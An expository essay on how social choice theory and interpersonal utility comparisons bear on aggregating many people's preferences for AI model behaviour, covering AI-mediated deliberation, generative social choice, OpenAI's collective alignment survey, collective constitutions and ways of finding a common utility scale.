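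The method uses only rankings, so it doesn't need to compare people's utilities, but like the Borda rule it violates independence. An earlier system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues combined the predicted scores directly, using rules that ranged from the utilitarian sum to the minimum. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says that approach rests on a questionable assumption, that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and warns that people might exaggerate their preferences.

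In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a trained human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Participants preferred a version revised after their criticisms over the first winning statement 64% to 68% of the time.

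People can have unequal influence even when the final count treats them equally. The system votes on each person's behalf by predicting their views, so people whose views it predicts wrongly have less say. The drafting model can also affect whose views count, because the voting rule can only choose among the model's drafts. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to the size of each group, but the revised statements gave the minority more than proportional weight.

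### A guarantee that compares levels

A single statement may leave some people unrepresented. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a list of k statements and match each one to an equal share of the n participants. A language model predicts people's utilities for new statements and writes statements to suit particular groups.

The guarantee, balanced justified representation, rules out complaints by coalitions of at least n/k people. Such a coalition has a complaint if, for some statement and some number θ, every member has a utility of at least θ for that statement but below θ for the statement matched to them. The process avoids these complaints by repeatedly finding the statement that gives the highest minimum utility to a large enough set of the remaining people, then removing those people.

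The same θ applies to everyone, so the guarantee requires level comparability. For example, the two members of a coalition might rate their matched statements 2 and 4, and another statement 3 and 5. Both prefer the other statement, but they have no complaint, because θ would have to be above 4 and at most 3. If the second person rated everything 2 points lower, the ratings would rise from 2 and 2 to 3 and 3, and θ = 3 would give them a complaint. A coalition can therefore gain a claim to representation because one member rates more harshly. Fish and colleagues explain that the obvious remedy, counting every change that benefits the whole coalition, can make the guarantee impossible to satisfy.

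A pilot surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements. Each person in a new sample of 100 was then matched to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person chose a rating below "well". The scale's seven labels help give people a common standard, but two people who are equally well represented may still choose different labels, such as "excellently" and "well".

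Fish and colleagues note that the numbers attached to these labels hardly matter, because the process gives the same result under any increasing transformation of the whole scale. Level comparability permits exactly these transformations. Their implementation departs slightly from this invariance, because it uses the expected value when the model's prediction of someone's rating is uncertain. An even chance of 1 or 6 has an expected value of 3.5, which is lower than a certain 4. If we square all the ratings, the order reverses, because the uncertain rating now has an expected value of 18.5 and the certain one becomes 16.

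They also tested whether the model could predict which of two people would rate the same statement higher, and it was right 83.3% of the time. The model can therefore predict the comparison the guarantee needs, but only if people's reported ratings are already comparable. The list of statements is also not a single objective, so a developer who wants one default answer still has to weigh its five statements about abortion against each other if they conflict.

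### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, participants ranked four possible responses rather than voting on rules.

A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the Spec on most questions, or that most people agreed with it on all of them while a minority agreed on hardly any.

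The researchers proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a person read the responses and wrote proposals. In the other, a model wrote proposals and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. If closeness means the share of pairs in the same order, the second method would ideally produce the ranking chosen by the Kemeny rule, which is the one that agrees with people on the most pairs. Like the Borda rule, the Kemeny rule ignores how strong people's preferences are. If every pair counts equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts has four times the influence of someone who reviewed 5.

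OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It considered its safety policy and risks that individual prompts could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. The company therefore decided how much the participants' preferences counted against these concerns. The researchers did not check the final proposals with the participants. They also note that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

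### When principles conflict

A constitution can postpone comparisons between people without removing them. Halpern and colleagues point out that the list of principles itself comes from aggregating preferences, and that someone must still use discretion to resolve conflicts between the principles. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left trade-offs to the model.

The consensus filter made trade-offs between values harder to settle. It excluded one statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two opinion groups disagreed about both. People can agree that two values matter but disagree about which should come first, so selecting for agreement keeps the values but removes the statements that rank them.

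Suppose a constitution has three principles that apply to Ann, Ben and Cat's question. From best to worst, helpfulness ranks the answers direct, balanced, decline. Showing all sides ranks them balanced, decline, direct. Avoiding harm ranks them decline, balanced, direct. If a developer draws one principle at random for each comparison and trains a reward model on the results, its scores follow the Borda rule, with principles in place of annotators. The next table shows the Borda totals when the constitution contains one, two or three versions of the principle about avoiding harm.

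| Versions of the harm principle | Direct | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Repeating a principle changes the winner from balanced to decline. To prevent such accidental weighting, Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, turning six about avoiding harm into three. But merging requires judging when two ideas are the same. In the final constitution, at least eight of the 75 principles concern truth or accuracy, and one concerns creativity. If the other 66 are neutral between an accurate response and a more creative one, drawing principles at random favors the accurate response about 55% of the time, a weighting no one voted for.

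Huang and colleagues mention that principles with higher consensus scores could instead be drawn more often. This would change little. The selected statements scored between 0.723 and 0.96, so the most popular would be drawn only about a third more often than the least popular. Moreover, the score measures how widely people support a principle, not how important they think it is.

Another option is to show a model all the principles and let it judge each case. How much of one principle can be traded for another then depends on the model. OpenAI found its Model Spec too open to interpretation for any ranking based on it to be fully objective, and warns that the results can vary with the model that applies it. A fixed order of priority would be more predictable, but it would let the smallest improvement on the first principle outweigh any loss on the second.

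Trading one principle off against another still means choosing between people. Ann and Cat may both vote for helpfulness and for avoiding harm, but Ann may care more about the first and Cat about the second. Any exchange rate between the principles then favors Ann or Cat, and the developer has to choose it without knowing how much each of them has at stake.

### When agreement is enough

Defenders of collective constitutions can reply that we don't need to know how strongly people feel if they already agree. The American data give this some support, since the gap between the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing with the median statement was about 75 percentage points. However, an easily accepted statement such as "AI should be respectful" leaves much undecided.

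The reply works if everyone prefers one response to another. In the earlier example, all three people preferred a direct answer to one that also ridiculed those who disagreed. Weak Pareto is therefore enough to justify choosing the first answer over the second, as a principle against ridicule would, without comparing anyone's gains and losses. But the principle doesn't help to choose between answering directly, giving a balanced answer and declining to answer, because the three people disagree about those.

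Without full agreement, we need to compare some people's gains with other people's losses, but the comparison can be rough. If 85% of people gain from a principle and 15% lose, it raises total welfare unless the average loss is more than 5.7 times the average gain. At 95% support, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain. It may be reasonable to assume that nobody has that much at stake in a rule about politeness. This is harder to assume about a rule that restricts medical information, because the few people who need the information may lose far more than everyone else gains.

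People also have to agree on how the model applies a principle, and Huang and colleagues warn that they may not, even when they agree on the principle in general. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior and asking them to judge particular cases. If people also agree about the cases where principles conflict, a developer can follow their judgments without setting an exchange rate between the principles. If they don't, the developer at least learns which conflicts it still has to resolve.

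A different defence relies on agreement about the process. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that AI should follow principles people widely regard as fair, and add that people may accept the result of a fair procedure even if they dislike some of the principles. Equal votes then give people an equal say without assuming that they have equal stakes. Participants in the American experiment voted only on the statements, so for this defence to cover the whole constitution, they would also have to accept the grouping method, the cut-off, the merging of statements and the way the model handles conflicts.

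## Where a common scale could come from

Setting an exchange rate between Ann's gains and Cat's requires a way to relate their units of utility. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa wrote that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure. Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines quote that remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and suggest that a change to the options that raises everyone's utility by the same amount could serve as one.

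### A change that everyone values equally

Write φₜ(x) for option x after we add t units of some good. Adding nothing must leave x as it was, and adding t units and then s more must have the same effect as adding t + s at once. The good is a common unit if

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every option x and every amount t that we can feasibly add. Money is a common unit if each person's utility equals the dollars they hold plus a term that depends only on other things. But the good can be any systematic change, such as increasing everything a household consumes by the same percentage.

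We can change a language model's policy by moving probability between responses. Suppose the assistant sometimes answers the contested question with gibberish, which Ann, Ben and Cat all rate 0. They all rate the balanced answer 4, so moving 25 percentage points of probability from gibberish to balanced raises everyone's expected rating by 1 point. That move is a common unit for their original ratings. Ann's 10-point gain when direct replaces decline is ten units, and Cat's 5-point loss is five. We can't tell from this unit who is better off. Caradonna and Raines prove that unit comparability permits exactly the rewritings that always preserve a common unit.

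They also give a test for whether a common unit exists. A person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises as we increase each feature of an option. Here the features are the probabilities of direct, balanced and decline, and gibberish gets the remaining probability, so the gradients are (12, 4, 2) for Ann, (3, 4, 5) for Ben and (1, 4, 6) for Cat. If the gradients span the same number of dimensions at every option, a common unit exists exactly when no weighted sum of them equals zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. The middle entry of every such sum is 4, so the ratings pass the test.

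The test works because a change that raises each person's utility at a rate of 1 also raises any such combination of utilities at a rate of 1, which is impossible if the combination's gradient is zero. Conversely, if no such combination has a zero gradient, some direction of change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Caradonna and Raines join these directions smoothly across the options.

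Suppose the assistant never produces gibberish, and Finn wants exactly the opposite of what Ann wants. He rates direct 2, balanced 10 and decline 12. Decline takes up the remaining probability, so Ann's gradient is (10, 2) and Finn's is (−10, −2). Averaging the two gives zero, so the test fails. Rescaling Finn's ratings doesn't help, because any change that pleases Ann still displeases him.

Putting gibberish back on the list, with Ann and Finn both rating it 0, restores a common unit, because moving probability from gibberish to a coin toss between direct and decline benefits them equally. So whether their utilities have a common unit depends on what else the assistant might say.

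When a common unit exists, only the utilitarian rule satisfies unit comparability, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Caradonna and Raines reuse d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 proof, which allowed every possible profile. They show that any numbers assigned to a finite set of options appear in some profile with a common unit. Because the 1977 proof uses only a few options at a time, it still works when only profiles with a common unit are allowed.

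### Several units for the same preferences

The same three people have other common units. The table shows the total for each answer under three of them.

| Change that serves as the unit | Direct | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 25 points of probability from gibberish to balanced | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Move all the probability from gibberish to direct | 3.00 | 5.67 | 7.83 |
| Multiply the probability of every answer except gibberish by about 2.7 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 4.09 |

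Each answer wins in one row. The first two rows use weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi derived. In the second, one unit is worth 12 points to Ann, 3 to Ben and 1 to Cat, so we divide their ratings by those numbers before adding. In the third row, the change multiplies everyone's expected rating by the same factor, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of each expected rating. Adding these logarithms ranks the answers in the same order as the Nash product.

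Caradonna and Raines derive these results for lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. Using a move of probability from the worst prize to the best as the unit gives everyone's utility the same range, which leads to relative utilitarianism. Ann, Ben and Cat agree on the worst response but not on the best, so they can't use that unit. If people's preferences vary enough, the only possible units are fixed moves of probability, multiplications like the one in the third row, and mixtures of the two.

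This partly answers critics who consider it arbitrary to add up utilities derived from gambles, since most other ways of assigning numbers to the same preferences have no common unit. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their numbers measure what people feel. They also accept that economic or moral considerations must decide between the units, so Harsanyi's problem of how to weight people's utilities remains, now as a choice of unit.

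### How well the theory fits AI outputs

The theory requires options that vary continuously in at least two dimensions, and utilities that vary smoothly with no flat points. A language model's policies meet these requirements if the model gives every response on a finite list a positive probability. Each person's expected utility is then smooth, and it has no flat points unless the person is indifferent between all the responses. As with Harsanyi's theorem, developers must still assume that annotators' ratings measure expected utility.

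The test also excludes little in this setting. With gibberish on the list, halving Ann's ratings leaves the three gradients pointing in independent directions, so the halved ratings also pass. This is usually true when a model has more possible responses than users. But if there are many users whose preferences depend on only a few features, most choices of scale fail. The test always imposes the useful restriction that two people with identical preferences over policies must have the same scale, because if one gradient is twice the other, twice the smaller minus the larger is zero.

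Individual responses fit less well, because we can't change a sentence by arbitrarily small amounts. We could treat responses as points in a continuous space of features such as length and tone. But then any ratings of a finite list of responses would be compatible with a common unit, so we could never rule one out from annotators' ratings alone.

Developers can instead choose what to treat as equal for everyone, as they do when they assume a common noise scale. The table lists other assumptions of this kind and the comparisons each would support if it held.

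| Source of the scale | What counts as equal | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A dollar's value to each person | Unit comparability |
| Equal vote budgets | Each person's overall stake in the listed questions | Unit comparability |
| Shared grades | The meaning of each grade | Level comparability |
| Imagining another person's position | Positions that the judge finds equally good | Full comparability |
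| Resources or capabilities | The same amount of the measured good | Full comparability or a common ratio scale |

### Money and vote budgets

Developers could ask how much each person would pay to get their preferred answer and add up the amounts, but this gives rich people more influence. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth and Cat has ten times as much money as Ann, Cat would pay ten times as much for the same gain in welfare. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, criticise economists who claim to avoid comparing people's welfare by approving any change whose winners could compensate its losers. They argue that this approach tacitly relies on the implausible assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

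In a tax example from *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, the choice of common unit changes which tax looks better. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them on the first of two goods. A planner can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If the common unit is a percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the total loss is 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second. If the planner adds up money-metric utilities instead, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks better. The ranking reverses because the richest household spends most of its income on the first good, and its losses count for more when measured in money.

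Equal budgets remove the effect of wealth. In quadratic voting, everyone receives the same number of points, and casting v votes on a question uses v² points. Suppose Ann's stakes in two questions are 8 and 6 and Ben's are 0.8 and 0.6, and every vote is equally likely to change a result. With 100 points each, both do best by casting 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second. The votes show how each person's two stakes compare, but because the budgets are equal, they don't show that Ann has ten times as much at stake as Ben.

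Each person's influence also depends on which questions are on the list. If developers add a third question in which Ann has a stake of 10 and Ben has none, her best votes on the first two fall to about 5.7 and 4.2, while his stay the same. She loses influence over the original questions because she also has a stake in the new one.

### Grades with shared meanings

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) propose that voters grade each option in a common language, such as the marks that schools or wine judges use. An option's final grade is the median of the grades it receives. Balinski and Laraki interpret Arrow's theorem as showing that a group without a common language can't reach consistent decisions.

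With three people, the median is the rule by rank that uses the middle position. It needs only level comparability, and it puts decline first in the example. It also limits what people can gain by exaggerating, so Cat gains nothing by raising her grade for decline from 6 to 60.

Balinski and Laraki insist that a grade is not a utility. A judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. Grades therefore suit annotation tasks, where people mostly give judgments, but they can't show who has more at stake.

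People may use the same scale labels in different ways. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 online workers to answer questions about their lives on a scale from 0 to 100, along with calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and some used more of the scale. These habits varied with demographics, and people who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher well-being.

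Apart from random errors, each person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's, which is the rewriting aᵢu + bᵢ that cardinal non-comparability permits. If we could estimate and remove each person's shift and stretch, we would have full comparability. Benjamin and colleagues found that the variation in well-being between people fell by more than half after they adjusted for these differences in scale use and for random error.

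Benjamin and colleagues attribute about three fifths of the variation in scale use to habits that carry over from one subject to another, so calibration questions about circles would miss the rest. With only a few such questions, estimates for individuals are also biased and noisy, so the researchers correct statistics such as averages and variances instead of each person's score. Developers could use this approach to compare large groups of annotators, but they could hardly use it to find Ann's factor.

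People may also space the points on a scale unevenly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) finds experimentally that their spacing is only mildly uneven, and re-examines more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being. Such unevenness usually doesn't change the direction of an effect, but it makes the relative sizes of effects unreliable. That is a serious problem for a utilitarian objective, which has to weigh a large gain for one person against small losses for others.

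### Being in another person's position

Harsanyi also suggested comparing people through extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person in one situation or another person in another. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Someone could prefer eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Such a preference compares their levels of well-being. Preferences between lotteries over such positions would also let us compare gains and losses.

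Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense. We can say that John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus, even though he could never choose which of them to be. But extended preferences give a common scale only if everyone shares them or we have a way to combine them. Harsanyi believed that everyone does share them at the most basic level. One argument for this is that preferences have causes, and once we include those causes in the description of a position, people have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Ann's upbringing may explain why she wants direct answers without being part of what she wants.

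If people's extended preferences differ, Greaves and Lederman see three possible outcomes, all unattractive for a theory that defines well-being by preferences:

- The combined ranking may contradict people's preferences about their own lives, for instance by ranking Makena's fish above her meat.
- It may leave a great many comparisons between people undecided.
- It may link preferences to well-being only through the whole system at once, with no independent starting point.

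Developers would face the same difficulty if they asked annotators to imagine being Ann and then being Cat. Each annotator's answers about Ann and Cat would be comparable, but the developers would still have to combine the annotators' different scales.

### Resources and capabilities

Objective measures can be compared across people without knowing their mental states. A developer could record whether users solved their problem, how much time they saved, or whether they got medical care when they needed it. Time saved has a natural zero, so it supports a common ratio scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that comparing people's resources, or what they are able to do and be, may be less morally problematic than comparing how far their desires are satisfied. Rawls, for example, applied maximin to primary goods such as income and opportunities, not to welfare.

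Equal resources can still leave people unequally well off. A blind user may get much less than a sighted one from the same image-heavy answer. Sen proposes measuring capabilities instead, such as being able to understand the answer and act on it. But people have many capabilities, so we have to compare different capabilities as well as different people. If one policy improves Ann's health and another improves Cat's education, someone must decide how large a gain in education is worth as much as a given gain in health.

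These measures are also of little use for conflicts of values. If Ann wants the assistant to take a position because she thinks neutrality is cowardly, no record of her health or the time she saved will show how much the answer matters to her.

### Facts about welfare or decisions about weight

Greaves and Lederman hold that some comparisons of welfare between people are plain facts. For example, a comfortable donor who gives up $5 loses much less welfare than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from a mosquito net. These facts needn't cover every case, and Pivato studied welfare comparisons that are incomplete in this way.

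If comparisons are factual, Ann's factor k has a correct value, or at least a range of defensible ones, and people with evidence should set the scale. A developer could ask researchers to estimate k using calibration questions, interviews and records of what happened to users. The researchers should publish their margins of error and let outsiders check the work. A public vote on k would make little sense, except as evidence about the voters.

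On the other view, saying that Ann's gain outweighs Cat's loss means deciding whose gain should count for more. According to Caradonna and Raines, economists broadly agree that any systematic method of comparison requires such outside value judgments. If so, being skilled at measurement doesn't give anyone the authority to choose k. Developers who set k by normalising reward scores have made a moral decision for their users, probably without telling them. The people affected, or a body that answers to them, would have a better claim to choose it.

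Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, combine the two views. They assume that life satisfaction is comparable between people, partly because it correlates with people's circumstances and behaviour. But they consider how much weight to give gains at different levels an ethical question, and they asked 2,068 people in Britain about it. If raising someone from 2 to 3 on a 10-point scale is worth 100, the median respondent valued a rise from 9 to 10 at 49. The answers roughly match a rule that adds the square roots of people's scores. This rule is a power mean, so it needs a common ratio scale.

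The survey doesn't fully separate fact from value, because it told respondents to use their own understanding of each level. Someone who thinks the step from 2 to 3 improves a person's life more than the step from 9 to 10 would value it more even if they cared only about total welfare. Many people also found the task hard, and those who said the questions made no sense to them showed no aversion to inequality.

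A developer who asked the public to set the weights would still have to choose a rule for combining their answers. Layard and Oparina used medians, partly because they thought the median voter's view should be decisive. The average answers imply a stronger aversion to inequality.

Rescaling a person's ratings has the same effect on a weighted sum as changing that person's weight, so a single factor can combine a measurement and a moral decision without showing how much comes from each. Developers could record the two separately. Suppose calibration shows that Ann's ratings are stretched to twice the common scale. Halving them corrects this, and decline wins. If a public panel then doubles her weight because she is facing a medical decision, direct wins again. The final numbers are the same as if nobody had adjusted anything, but new evidence about Ann's ratings would be a reason to revise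 only the scale correction, and objections to the panel's decision would concern only the weight.
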